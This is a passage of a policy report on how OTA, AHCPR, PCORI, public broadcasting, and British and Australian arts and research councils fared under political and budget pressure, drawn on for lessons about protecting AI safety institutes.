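The broadcasters eventually won in court on March 31, 2026, when Judge Randolph Moss permanently blocked Trump's May 2025 order. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which had supported NPR in the case, quotes his finding that the government may not use its spending power "to punish or suppress disfavored expression". By then the corporation had already voted to dissolve, so the part of the order addressed to it no longer mattered. AP expected an appeal (*Judge blocks Trump's executive order to end federal funding for PBS*, 2026).

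The ruling left the rescission in place. It might make grants from federal agencies possible again, such as the $23 million for educational television that the Education Department had cancelled, according to WTTW News' *Trump’s Move to End Federal Funding for NPR and PBS Was Unconstitutional*. But such grants would not replace the corporation's annual $535 million, and *President’s FY 2027 Budget*, a page by the campaign group Protect My Public Media, reports that Trump requested no money for stations in 2027.

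### What the delay was worth

For fifty years, forward funding made it hard to use the regular budget as Springer had in January 1972. Members of Congress could still threaten the corporation over a programme, but to act on the threat quickly they had to get a separate law past both houses and the president. Reagan failed to get such a law in 1985, and Bush failed repeatedly. The corporation lost part of its money in 1981 and 1995 but survived.

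Forward funding was not the corporation's only protection. Congress had supported the corporation by huge majorities in 1972, when it had no forward funding, and stations in hundreds of districts gave members of both parties a reason to keep paying. Forward funding also did nothing about pressure from inside the corporation. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Corporation for Public Broadcasting* describes a board that became partisan despite its legal safeguards, with Republican majorities more likely to find liberal bias in the programmes.

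The delay gave no protection once a president and a majority in each house all wanted to end the funding. In 2025 those majorities were very small. If one member of the House had switched sides on June 12, the vote would have been tied and the bill would have failed.

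## Two evaluation bodies before the US Congress of 1995

After Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994, they targeted two bodies that, like an AI safety institute, produced assessments. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised Congress on science and technology, and Congress closed it in September 1995. The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR), part of the federal health department, reviewed the evidence on medical treatments. It survived but stopped issuing the guidelines that had made it a target.

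### A board split down the middle

Congress created OTA in 1972 because it no longer wanted to depend on the executive branch for technical advice. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, from the Congressional Research Service, quotes Representative Chuck Mosher's complaint that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies".

OTA's board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the two parties regardless of which one controlled Congress. The chair alternated between the two houses. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss the director early, though neither party could do so alone.

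The even split protected the director better than it protected the reports. The board had to approve a full report before release, so six members of one party could in principle have blocked it. A board meant to prevent suppression would need a rule that only a majority could stop a report.

Only the board, a committee chair, or the director in consultation with the board could ask for a full assessment. A chair could also pass on a request from the committee's senior minority member. *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, gives the best account of how the process worked. OTA's staff often suggested studies to committees, which then formally requested them. Once the board approved a study, a small team ran it with a panel of 12 to 20 outside experts, which was supposed to include people from industry, labour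 and consumer groups. As many as 100 outsiders might criticise a draft.

The team decided which of the reviewers' criticisms to accept. When it sent the final draft to the director, it attached a memo listing the main objections and its answers. The board received the same memo, so its members could see what the team had rejected and why. The whole process took one to two years and produced 200 to 300 pages at an average cost of $500,000.

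OTA's reports set out policy options and the likely consequences of each, without recommending one. Peter Blair, a former assistant director, explains in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that OTA's first assessment did make recommendations, which the staff came to regard as a mistake. He gives the example of a study of electricity deregulation in the 1980s, when many power companies were warning that the system would fall apart. OTA found that deregulation was technically possible if the government went about it carefully, and left Congress to decide whether it was a good idea. Leary (1995) writes in the New York Times article *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* that supporters were proud that both sides quoted the reports in debates.

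Unlike an AI safety institute, OTA ran no tests of its own, because the 1972 law forbade it to operate laboratories. It relied on other people's research and on documents that the committee chairs on its board could help it get from reluctant agencies.

The balanced board did not win trust immediately. According to Erica Goldman's *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), by 1977 the founding director had resigned, a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office, and the board's Republican vice-chair had quit. Board members also had their own aides working inside OTA. The board then gave up its role in hiring staff and choosing advisory panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, made a point of staying out of partisan fights. These changes seem to have mattered more than the equal split of seats, which had been in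 place from the start.

### The paper on missile defence

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against nuclear missiles. OTA hired Ashton Carter, a researcher who later became secretary of defense, to study whether lasers and similar weapons in space could provide such a shield. Carter (1984) concluded in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* that the prospect was too distant for the public or the government to count on.

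The Defense Department formally asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors". Gibbons had three analysts review it, they told him to keep it, and OTA refused the request. This was plain content pressure, aimed at one finding after publication. OTA could refuse because Congress appointed its board and funded its work, and the Pentagon controlled neither. A testing unit inside the department would have found it much harder to refuse after embarrassing the department over its own policy.

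The critics had a fair complaint about procedure. Carter's study was a "background paper", a category that did not need the board's approval, and it cost $29,700, $300 below the most the director could spend without asking the board. So a paper on one of the most disputed defence questions of the day skipped the review that OTA's full reports went through. Carter had also co-chaired a forum for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the missile shield. He and an OTA manager had shown the draft to an Army office, but nobody formally checked it for secrets. OTA and the Pentagon later began drafting a standard clearance procedure.

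Blair, who was at OTA at the time, denies that the paper was partisan. He says it addressed only whether the system would work, and that the evidence then was fairly clear that it would not work as first planned. He may well be right, but OTA would have been in a stronger position if its most controversial paper had gone through its strictest review.

The anger lasted as OTA published two more critical studies of missile defence, in 1985 and 1988. Senator Jesse Helms, who led the attack on the arts endowment a year later, called its work on the subject "both pernicious and distorted". Even so, Congress did not punish OTA through its budget at the time. Its funding rose from $14.8 million in 1984 to $15.6 million in 1985, and was $21.3 million in 1995. Adjusted for inflation, it peaked in 1992, eight years after Carter's paper. Warner had asked only for a thorough review of the office, and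 wrote that it performed "an important function for Congress".

### Why Congress closed it

By 1995 OTA cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1% of what Congress spent on itself. The new majority had promised to shrink Congress along with the rest of the government. Its spending bill also cut House committee staff by 33%, according to the Congressional Record (1995). The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that spring that GAO, the government's audit office, faced a 25% cut to its $449 million budget. That cut would have saved about $112 million, five times as much as closing OTA. But as Blair points out, closing OTA let members claim they had abolished an entire agency.

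Ron Packard, the California Republican in charge of the bill in the House, argued that OTA duplicated the work of GAO and the Congressional Research Service, though he conceded that OTA had "done a good job". The duplication argument was fairly weak. OTA's *The OTA Legacy* points out that GAO mainly evaluated existing programmes and the research service supplied quick information, while OTA did longer and more technical studies.

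The complaint that OTA was too slow had more merit. Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, said that reports had arrived after Congress had written the laws they could have influenced. OTA's director, Roger Herdman, admitted that this sometimes happened, but said his staff would testify or send interim results if a committee asked.

OTA also had few supporters left. Its main clients had been committee leaders, and the election replaced them. About a third of the members were new and, in Blair's account, neither knew nor cared what OTA was. Gibbons, by then President Bill Clinton's science adviser, described the problem to Leary: "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." Restricting who could ask for studies had kept requests manageable and helped keep OTA's work good, but it also meant that most members would lose nothing if the office closed.

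It is harder to say how much the missile-defence studies mattered. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, described OTA as "a staff-driven bureaucracy made up largely of liberal Democrats", and Packard told members that the Speaker opposed saving it, so party feeling clearly played some part. But Blair doubts that missile defence was the main cause. His opinion carries some weight because a former employee might be expected to prefer the explanation that OTA was closed for telling the truth. Harry Reid, a Democratic senator, also wanted it closed. *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), by COSSA, an association of social scientists, quotes him calling it "a luxury".

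The House nearly saved OTA. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who sat on OTA's board, proposed cutting its budget to $15 million and moving it into the Library of Congress. On June 21 the House accepted his wording by 228 votes to 201, then rejected the amendment as a whole by 214 to 213. AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) reports that Democrats protested that the Republican leadership had ignored two Democratic members who were still trying to vote. The leaders agreed to repeat the vote the next day, and the amendment passed by 220 to 204, as the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) confirms.

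In July the Senate voted 54 to 45 to set aside a similar attempt to save OTA, and the negotiators who reconciled the two bills dropped the agency altogether. It closed on September 29. Most of the staff worked until then, and Herdman expected them to publish 60 to 65 reports that year, compared with the usual 50 or so.

Closing OTA meets the definition of defunding, but most of the evidence suggests the decision was legitimate. Congress was OTA's client, and a client may dismiss an adviser. Congress closed OTA openly, in a year when it also cut nearly every other part of its own budget. OTA's balanced board could not prevent the closure, because a board can only protect a body from interference in its work, and the threat came from a budget vote. The House also did not appoint its half of the board in 1995.

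An AI safety institute could end up in the same position if only a few people at the top of government use its findings. UK AISI now works for the prime minister's office. If a new prime minister had no interest in it, its survival might depend on whether other ministers, MPs or regulators relied on its tests.

### Thirty years of attempts to revive it

Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA. The office's board, duties and powers are still on the statute book, and Congress could probably restart it just by voting it money. Yet OTA has had no staff for more than thirty years, so a statutory footing offers little protection against defunding.

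GAO has taken over part of OTA's work. In 2002, at Congress's request, it published a trial assessment of using fingerprints, faces and other physical features to identify people at the border. By the end of 2019 it had produced 16 technology assessments. OTA published about 750 documents in a similar number of years, though that figure includes short papers. In 2019 GAO set up a larger science team, which it planned to expand from 49 people to as many as 140. Blair thinks GAO's version still lacks the peer review and outside advisers that made OTA's studies good.

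Several members of Congress have tried to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018) reports that the House rejected the idea by 236 votes to 191 in 2017, and by 217 to 195 a year later, when the proposal was to restart it with just $2.5 million. In 2019 the House voted to give OTA $6 million, but the final law did not include the money.

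The latest attempt began on October 29, 2026, when four Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced a bill for a Congressional Office of Technology. Mark Takano, its lead sponsor, said Congress "cannot continue flying blind into the future" (U.S. Representative Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks, which deals with the old complaint about slowness. Two weeks is long enough to summarise what experts already know, but OTA needed 18 months or more for a typical study. Goldman thinks a new office most needs to give quick and useful answers, since OTA earned the trust of both parties but closed because too few members used it.

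The bill doesn't specify any funding (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*). If Congress passed it in that form, the revived office would be in the same position as OTA is now, authorized by law but without money, until a separate spending law funded it.

### The guideline on back pain

OTA's critics mostly objected to its cost and its politics. AHCPR's most damaging opponents were people whose income its work threatened.

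Congress created AHCPR in 1989 with little opposition, according to Gray, Gusmano and Collins's *AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research* (2003). One of its jobs was to sponsor guidelines for doctors. For each guideline, it assembled a panel of outside experts, who reviewed the research on a condition and advised on how to treat it. It issued 19 guidelines, on subjects including bedsores and unstable angina.

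The 1994 guideline on acute low back pain suggested that most patients did not need spinal fusion, an operation that permanently joins bones in the spine. Back surgeons organised a campaign to persuade Congress to gut the agency. Government Executive's *Reinventing a Health Agency* (1997) cites a Chicago Tribune report that the guideline had "nearly destroyed" the agency.

AHCPR had no power to forbid an operation, but insurers and state governments could use its advice when deciding what to pay for. The agency listed some that did in a 1996 publication, *AHCPR-sponsored guidelines help users increase quality*. Kentucky had begun requiring insurers to judge injured workers' claims for back treatment by a state standard that closely followed the agency's guideline. Official bodies in seven other states, including California and Texas, had used the guideline or were using it to develop their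 own standards.

Suppose that a guideline like this saves $100 million a year in unnecessary surgery, that 100 million insured people share the saving, and that 4,000 surgeons share the loss. Each insured person gains a dollar and probably never notices. Each surgeon loses $25,000, knows who is to blame, and has a good reason to call a member of Congress. The public gains as much in total as the surgeons lose, but no insured person gains enough to organise a campaign for the guideline.

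The surgeons may also have been sincere. A doctor who had watched patients recover after an operation could believe that the panel had misread the evidence, and doctors in general were more suspicious of guidelines then than they became later. The programme also had weaknesses. GAO told Congress in 1995 that the agency planned to make its guidelines more timely and better presented, in response to criticism. Primary care doctors told GAO's staff that the earliest guidelines were not widely used. So the agency was costing some specialists money before it had become useful to most doctors.

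The agency also had political problems. Health Policy Exchange (2013), a health policy blog, notes that people associated it with Clinton's failed health insurance plan, and that it had few defenders left in the new Republican Congress. It was therefore already vulnerable when the surgeons attacked it, and it's impossible to say whether they could have done as much damage in 1993.

Gray and his colleagues write that AHCPR "narrowly escaped being eliminated" in 1995. In the trade magazine Managed Care (1999), its spokeswoman, Karen Migdail, recalled "a near-death experience". She also said that the agency was "cut in half", though this is a recollection rather than a budget figure.

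The agency ended its guideline programme in 1996 and began paying outside centres to review the evidence on treatments. It left other organisations to turn the reviews into advice. In 1999 Congress renewed it with overwhelming support as the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The new name dropped the word "policy", much as the US centre's new name dropped "safety" in 2025.

This looks more like punishment for a particular finding than OTA's treatment does. The agency gave up only the final step of telling doctors what to do with the government's authority. It kept the staff and methods to review research, and a good review of the research on spinal surgery can still lead an insurer to stop paying for the surgery.

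The bargain kept the agency going for a generation. In 2025 the health department announced that it would fold the agency into a new Office of Strategy as part of a much wider reorganisation. Although Congress had set the agency's name and duties in law, the announcement alone put its separate existence in doubt.

### A fee on every insured person

In 2010 Congress set up the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI) to fund more research comparing medical treatments, and gave it a very different design. PCORI is a nonprofit corporation outside the government. The comptroller general, who heads GAO, appoints most of its board, which by law includes patients, doctors, insurers and makers of drugs and medical devices. The comptroller general serves a single fifteen-year term, so a new president normally inherits one and can't quickly remake the board. Because drug and device makers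 have seats, they can raise complaints within PCORI instead of asking Congress to abolish it.

PCORI also gets its money without an annual vote. Insurers, and employers who run their own health plans, pay a fee into a trust fund for each person they cover. *IRS Adjusts PCORI Fee* (2025), published by IFEBP, an association for people who manage employee benefits, gives the rate as $3.84 for plan years ending between October 2025 and September 2026. At that rate, the fee raises $38.4 million a year for every ten million people covered, nearly four times what Congress votes for the US centre.

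The fee also rises each year with national health spending. It rose about 11% from the previous rate of $3.47 without Congress having to vote for an increase. The fee is paid mostly by people whose income PCORI's findings don't threaten, which would not be true of a levy on AI developers.

The fee's weak point is its expiry date. It was due to end on September 30, 2019, and Congress did not extend it until that December, according to EY's *New amount for PCORI fee calculation increases to $3.84 per covered life* (2025). The extension was for ten years, so in 2029 opponents can end the fee by blocking another extension, whereas before then they would have to pass a law. A new president will have taken office that January.

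Congress also restricted how PCORI may judge whether a treatment is good value. Health economists often measure a treatment's benefit in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a year in good health, and can then calculate the cost of each such year. Suppose one drug provides an extra year of good health for $20,000 and another does so for $200,000. PCORI may fund research showing that both drugs work, but it may not set a limit of, say, $100,000 per year of good health and conclude that the second drug is poor value.

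There was a serious argument for the ban. Disability groups have long objected that the measure gives a lower value to extra years of life if the person will spend them disabled. But the ban also suited companies that sell expensive treatments. The ban is legitimate control by the working test, because Congress imposed it openly and before PCORI had studied anything. It still rules out one of the conclusions most useful to anyone who pays for health care and most likely to cost a manufacturer money.

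PCORI has so far survived under this design. In 2026 insurers and employers were still paying the fee, and the IRS's *10-Year extension of Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund fee* refers them to the current rate. It is unclear whether PCORI has survived because its income is hard to stop or because Congress forbade it to reach the kind of conclusion that would make powerful enemies. AHCPR had an easier time once it gave up guidelines, even though it had no trust fund.

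### When a test costs a company sales

An AI company could be in the same position as the spine surgeons. Suppose a testing body reports that a model's safeguards are easy to get around, and a hospital chain cancels a $50 million contract with the company. The company knows what it lost and which report caused the loss, but the patients whose records are now a little safer will never hear about it. If the company then lobbies for a smaller testing budget, few people are likely to oppose the cut.

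The imbalance may be worse now than in 1995. The surgeons had to organise thousands of people, while a large AI company can act alone, and its chief executive may already be in contact with the president on other matters.

However, AI companies compete with each other in a way the surgeons did not. The guideline threatened everyone who performed spinal fusions, so they could all agree to fight it. A bad result for one AI company's model helps its rivals, who may want the tester to continue. The tester would lose this protection if it criticised the whole industry, for example by reporting that no company's safeguards were adequate for the next generation of models.

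A testing body can also choose how much to conclude. AHCPR got into trouble by telling doctors what to do, and had less trouble when it summarised the evidence and let others draw the conclusion. OTA had worked that way since its first assessment. UK AISI and the US centre already do something similar when they publish a model's score without saying whether anyone should buy the model. However neutrally they report scores, they will lose some of their distance from commercial decisions if governments make a test result a condition of sale, as some of the American bills would.

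The health agency's panels worked mainly from published research, so angry surgeons could attack the guideline but could not take away the evidence behind it. An AI testing body lacks this advantage unless a law backs it, because a company that dislikes one of its reports can withhold its next model without needing a vote in Congress.

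## British arts and research councils

Politicians got around the laws that founded OTA and AHCPR. In Britain, arts and research funders rely more on convention, a rule that politicians follow even though no court will enforce it. A convention works if ministers expect breaking it to hurt them politically and the people who run the funding body will defend the convention. Both conditions came under strain in 2022 and 2023.

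### Who decides where, and who decides whom

Under the arm's-length principle, ministers set the arts budget and its broad aims, while an independent council decides which artists and companies get the money. The principle goes back to the Arts Council, which received its royal charter in 1946. Its founder, the economist John Maynard Keynes, had described the plan in a radio talk the year before. He wanted a semi-independent body with modest funds and argued that nobody can tell an artist which direction to take. Jennie Lee, the arts minister, repeated the idea in a 1965 policy paper: "No one would wish state patronage to dictate taste".

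Arts Council England is both a charity and a public body. The culture department oversees it, and the government appoints its governing National Council. Even if a minister only sets the aim for funding, that aim can be so detailed that it largely determines who gets the money.

On February 18, 2022 the Conservative culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, wrote to Sir Nicholas Serota, the chair of Arts Council England. The council was spending £21 a head in London and an average of £6 elsewhere, and Dorries (2022) instructed it to narrow the gap. It had to spend an extra £43.5 million outside London over three years. It also had to cut its regular grants to London organisations by £24 million a year, £16 million of it from April 2023 and the rest by April 2025, partly by helping London companies move out of the city. An annex acknowledged that the choice of organisations "rests entirely with"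 the council.

The budget figures limited the council's choices more than the annex did. Its chief executive, Darren Henley, told MPs that four organisations had received 43% of the London budget in the previous round, and that London would still get £152 million after the first cut (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2022). That implies about £168 million before the cut. To save £24 million without reducing the four largest grants, the council would have had to cut funding for the other London organisations by roughly a quarter.

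### English National Opera

In November 2022 the council announced that English National Opera (ENO) would lose its regular grant of £12.6 million a year, equal to more than half of the London cut. Henley told MPs a month later that he did not think the company was failing, but that "we cannot fund them in London." He had not consulted the company beforehand, because every grant depended on all the others.

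The council then reversed its decision on most of the money. The table draws on Hatton's *Nadine Dorries hits out at Arts Council England over cuts to opera* (2023), an announcement by English National Opera, Gramophone's *Arts Council grants security for ENO until 2026* (2023), the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) and the trade publication ArtsProfessional.

| When | What the council offered ENO |
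|---|---|
| Before the decision | £12.6 million a year (ArtsProfessional gives £12.38 million) |
| November 2022 | £17 million over three years, if the company left London |
| January 2023 | £11.46 million for 2023–24, including work at its London theatre |
| April 2023 | Another £24 million set aside for the next two years, making £35.46 million over three |
| August 2023 | The £24 million confirmed, and the deadline for moving its main base put back from March 2026 to March 2029 |
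| April 2026 | £12.8 million a year, for work in Manchester and London |

According to ArtsProfessional's figures, the company ended up with about 5% less over the three years than before, ignoring inflation. It still had to find a new main base.

Dorries, who had left office two months before the decision, was furious. She accused the council of a "stunt" to discredit the policy of moving money to poorer places. She also complained, Hatton reports, that ministers have "no say and no control" over the public money such bodies spend. The council replied that it had carried out her instruction.

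Under the working test, her letter was not political interference, because it was general, the council published it, and it came before anyone had chosen the grants. Her anger is also decent evidence that she had not been targeting the opera company, although she may have been trying to avoid the blame. Henley and Serota told MPs in 2026 that no minister had intervened over a particular grant. They had their own reputations to protect, but nothing in the letter contradicts them.

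Critics reply that a minister can't decide where the money goes without affecting who gets it. One member of the House of Lords made this argument in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Arts Council England* (2022), and a writer in the art magazine Apollo thought the arm's-length principle "dead and buried". The argument fairly describes what happened, but accepting it as an objection would rule out almost any regional policy. Taxpayers in Wolverhampton help to pay for the arts, and an elected government may decide that more of the money should be spent there. The instruction was legitimate, though the size and speed of the cut brought it close to being illegitimate.

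The council handled the cut badly. In February 2022 it could have published a calculation of how losing £24 million would affect the largest London companies, and asked Dorries whether she still wanted the cut. She would then have had to defend the consequences or change the figure. An AI safety institute could do the same if a minister told it to halve its spending on a danger that only one of its teams worked on.

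The council's reversal is harder to judge. On December 8 Henley said that the government's instruction had not changed, yet the following month the council agreed to pay for a programme in London, so it had more discretion than he had suggested. A private request from a minister to rescue the company would have been a clearer breach than anything in Dorries's letter, but Henley's denial covers orders to fund an organisation as well as orders to drop one.

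### The Hodge review

The Labour government asked Baroness Margaret Hodge, a Labour peer and former minister, to review the council. She wrote in her December 2025 report, *Arts Council England*, that almost everyone she consulted wanted to keep the arm's-length principle. Many criticised the previous government's "perceived interference" in the last round of grants, and some were concerned that the council had not defended itself. Hodge herself thought that attempts at political control had increased and had "to stop".

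Hodge was blunter in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026). She blamed Dorries's intervention and "the way that it was done", and said the council should have "stood firm". The evening before, an opera group had told her it had been advised not to apply for a grant because it had the wrong postcode. Hodge belongs to the party that opposed Dorries, and many of the people she consulted had lost money or feared losing it. But her criticism of the council's passivity seems right even if the instruction was proper.

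Her most useful proposals for independence were about money. She suggested extending regular grants from three years to five, promising the best organisations at least 80% of their funding in the next round, and considering a £250 million endowment for the council.

Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, wrote in the *Government response to the recommendations from the independent review of Arts Council* (2026) that she was accepting every recommendation. The government's press release of the same day, *Reformed Arts Council*, described this more accurately as "accept or explore". The government agreed to protect the arm's-length principle but did not propose a law to do so. Instead, eighty years after the council's charter, it promised to work with the council on a "mutually agreed understanding" of what the principle means in practice.

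In April 2026 the MP Natasha Irons asked Serota and Henley what concrete safeguards now existed. Serota's main answer was that the government and the council were both committed to a National Council with expertise and the willingness to disagree with ministers. Ministers appoint the National Council, so this safeguard depends on the people it is supposed to restrain. Henley added that the council never tells artists what to put on a stage. This does protect artists, but Irons had asked about safeguards for the council itself.

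Labour also steers money to particular places. In a letter to MPs in June, the arts minister, Murray (2026), described a list of 81 priority places that his department had agreed with the council. Dorries's instruction had also relied on a jointly agreed list. The two governments differ less over whether ministers may do this than over how politely they do it and whether London loses funding as a result.

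### A principle with an invented past

British research funding has a similar convention, the Haldane principle, under which researchers rather than ministers decide which projects to fund. Its supporters usually trace it to a 1918 report by Lord Haldane, a Liberal politician, on the organisation of government.

The historian David Edgerton thinks this history of the Haldane principle is largely made up. He reports in *The 'Haldane Principle' and other invented traditions in science policy* that searches of Parliament's records, the journal *Nature* and a large library of academic articles found no such principle before the 1960s. They did find two unrelated ideas with the same name, one about how to divide work between departments and one from Haldane's nephew, a biologist. Sir Harry Melville, who ran the main research council, published a very full account of the council in 1962 that doesn't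 mention the principle.

Edgerton says that Lord Hailsham, the Conservative minister for science, invented the Haldane principle in 1963. The following year Hailsham used it to attack Labour's new Ministry of Technology, saying that independent councils had overseen industrial research since 1915. A Labour MP, Austen Albu, had already mocked the Conservatives for "the discovery of a new scientific principle".

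Edgerton does not deny that earlier governments refrained from controlling what they funded. He writes that between the wars people saw central funding without central control as the mark of a free society, so the practice is older than its name. A convention can also work well even if the accepted account of its origins is false, as long as people follow it.

The lack of a founding text matters more, because it lets politicians define the principle themselves. Hailsham's version was about councils of industrialists and scientists. By 2009 the minister John Denham was saying that researchers should set detailed priorities and the government should set the overall strategy. Edgerton remarked that Elena Ceaușescu, the wife of Romania's communist dictator, could have accepted the part about researchers. A later government paper, quoted by the science policy blog Soft Machines, cited the principle,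 which was meant to restrain ministers, as recognising "the legitimate role of Ministers" in large investments.

### What Parliament wrote down

The *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* put the Haldane principle into law. It also created UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which combines seven research councils with two other funders. Under section 103, the minister "must have regard to" the principle when giving the councils money, setting conditions on it or formally directing how they spend it. The act defines the principle as the idea that "decisions on individual research proposals are best taken following an evaluation" of their quality and likely impact, for example by peer review.

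This was a gain, because somebody could now take a minister to court for ignoring the principle. But the definition is narrower than the convention. It doesn't mention researchers or ministers, and it doesn't specify who decides after the evaluation. A minister who must "have regard" to the principle has to consider it, but can still act against it.

Suppose reviewers rank 100 proposals and recommend the first 30, and a minister wants to fund number 60 instead of number 10. The reviewers have evaluated the proposals, and the minister can say that he considered the principle and had a strong reason to depart from it. A court might still find his direction unreasonable, but section 103 doesn't plainly forbid it.

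The section also leaves ministers free to set the total budget, to favour engineering over medicine, or to build a new institute in a marginal constituency. It doesn't cover the appointment of the people who run UKRI. It applies only to grants and formal directions, so it doesn't cover a minister's phone call to the chief executive.

Parliament wrote a firmer rule elsewhere in the same act. Ministers may not direct Research England, the part of UKRI that funds English universities, by reference to particular research programmes or to the criteria for appointing academic staff. This prohibition leaves much less to a minister's judgement. UK AISI has no statute, and a law for it would need similar wording, because a minister who only had a duty to have regard to the testers' independence could consider it briefly and still delay their report.

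### The letter of October 28, 2023

On October 26, 2023, Research England announced the members of a group to advise it on equality and diversity. Two days later Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, wrote to UKRI's chief executive, Ottoline Leyser, and published the letter on X. She accused members of sharing "extremist views" on the war between Israel and Hamas, and said some had expressed sympathy or support for Hamas, which is illegal in Britain. Her "strong preference" was that UKRI close the group immediately and investigate, according to Research Professional News' *Investigation finds no grounds for science secretary's request to shut down advisory panel*. She gave UKRI one working day to reply.

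UKRI suspended the group and hired an outside investigator. The suspension lasted until March 5, 2024, when UKRI's board announced the result. In *Outcome of investigation*, the board said it had found no breach of the group's terms, no public evidence of support for a banned organisation or of extremist material, and no grounds to remove anyone. It invited the group to start work again, and Donelan's department accepted the findings.

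That same day Donelan withdrew her claim about one of the members, Professor Kate Sang, who had begun a libel action. The department paid Sang £15,000 in damages without admitting liability, according to the BBC's *Michelle Donelan's false Hamas claim about academic cost taxpayer £15,000*. It also spent £19,385 on legal costs, The Independent reported. Times Higher Education found through a freedom of information request that UKRI's investigation cost another £23,280 (*UKRI investigation of Donelan claims cost taxpayers another £23K*). In total, taxpayers paid almost £58,000.

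Donelan's letter fails two parts of the working test because it was about particular people and she sent it after their appointment. Publishing a letter normally counts in a minister's favour, but here it put UKRI under pressure. The letter was not a formal direction under the 2017 act, as Wonkhe's *Can the Secretary of State tell UKRI what to do* pointed out, so UKRI had no legal duty to do what she wanted. Section 103 offered no protection, because nobody was choosing between research proposals.

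UKRI had to investigate, as any public body would, because support for a terrorist organisation is a grave accusation. It refused to close the group at once, and its investigation reached a conclusion that embarrassed the minister. But it could have let the group keep working during the investigation. By suspending everyone for four months, it gave Donelan much of what she had asked for before anyone had tested the evidence. Several academics resigned from UKRI's volunteer grant-review panels, apparently in protest at the suspension.

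The effects continued after the inquiry ended. The group's chair, Kamna Patel, resigned in June 2024. In *Resignation letter from Research England EDI advisory group chair*, Patel (2024) wrote that nobody had told her the specific accusations against her or apologised afterwards. She also objected to new social media guidance for outside advisers and to a plan to publish the group's advice, which she said was not required of any other Research England advisory group. Her letter gives one side of a bitter dispute. Still, publishing every group's advice would protect advisers from private pressure, but requiring it only of the group that had angered a minister looks more like a penalty.

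### Appointments, budgets and reorganisations

The UCL Policy Lab, a research centre at University College London, looked for similar weaknesses in 24 British public bodies. *Strengthening the institutions we rely on* (Pagel, McKee and Flynn, 2025) found that ministers appoint almost all of the leaders and have wide discretion over whom they choose. Most of the bodies also depend heavily on ministers for money. A third of the bodies had no statutory status, according to Lab News' *UK science institutions ‘vulnerable’ to political interference, warns report* (2025). A government could dismantle the Met Office, which forecasts the weather, or the UK Health Security Agency with very little parliamentary scrutiny.

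These findings describe what ministers could do but don't show how often they do it, and a minister with wide discretion may still appoint an excellent scientist. Research England, which has an interest in the answer, partly funded the study, but the conclusions about appointments and legal status rest on published rules that anyone can check. The report considered UKRI one of the especially vulnerable bodies, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Learn lessons from US’ and stop political interference, UK told* (2025), even though a detailed law governs it.

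Reorganisation can unintentionally weaken a body. The seven research councils used to have their own prominent chief executives, some of whom criticised the government in public. According to an article from the Science Media Centre, which helps journalists report on science, merging the councils into UKRI reduced that independence, and by 2023 UKRI felt unable to tell Donelan "to take a running jump". With a single funder, a minister has only one person to put pressure on, although a large funder could in principle be harder to bully than seven small ones.

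The Institute for Government's *When should public bodies exist* (2023) describes a more gradual loss, in which ministers keep agencies under closer control and so reduce their independence "in practice, if not in theory". The institute also suspects that prejudice against unelected bodies, or a habit of centralising power, influenced some past abolitions, including that of the Audit Commission, which checked local councils' spending. In April 2025 the government began a review of all its arm's-length bodies to save money and remove duplication, and the review was still going on in January 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Arms Length Bodies* (2026).

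Pagel and colleagues want legal protection for the most important scientific bodies, qualified leaders, more oversight by Parliament instead of ministers, and freedom to publish. The polling company More in Common found support for independent bodies among voters of every party. Most people did not want a new government, even one they had voted for, to take more control of these bodies.

People can tell a pollster this without giving anything up. UKRI needs unpaid experts to judge its grants, so the reviewers who resigned in 2023 gave it a more practical reason to care about its independence. Engineers at an AI safety institute could put similar pressure on a minister who suppressed a report by resigning themselves.

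## Australian arts and research councils

Between 2004 and 2021, Australian ministers rejected 32 research grants that the Australian Research Council (ARC) had recommended. In 2024 Parliament gave most of the ministers' power over grants to a board, which makes Australia the clearest case of a country changing its law to fix political interference. The law already gave the country's arts council similar protection, but one minister still took much of its money, and ten years later its board dropped an artist within hours of criticism in Parliament.

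### How a grant reached the minister

The Australian Research Council (ARC) funds university research in every field except medicine. *Australian Research Council Amendment (Review Response) Bill 2023*, a parliamentary library briefing by Prior and Brennan, describes how the council chose projects under the old law. At least two specialists assessed each application in writing, and the applicants could reply. At least two members of the College of Experts, a pool of 318 senior researchers, then considered the application, the assessments and the reply. A committee discussed the resulting ranking and recommended projects to the ARC's chief executive, who also considered a statement of how each project served the national interest. Fewer than one in five applications succeeded.

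The chief executive sent the list to the education minister, and no project could receive money until the minister had approved it. In most years approval was a formality. But the old law, quoted in Australian Book Review's *The education minister's jackboots*, provided that the minister "may (but is not required to) rely solely on recommendations" from the council. A minister who disliked a project could decline to approve it.

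### Thirty-two vetoes

*Trusting Australia's Ability* (Sheil, Dodds and Hutchinson 2023), the review that led to the new law, lists the ministers who did this. The table combines that list with press reports and Senate records.

| When | Minister | Grants | Reason given | What the public learned |
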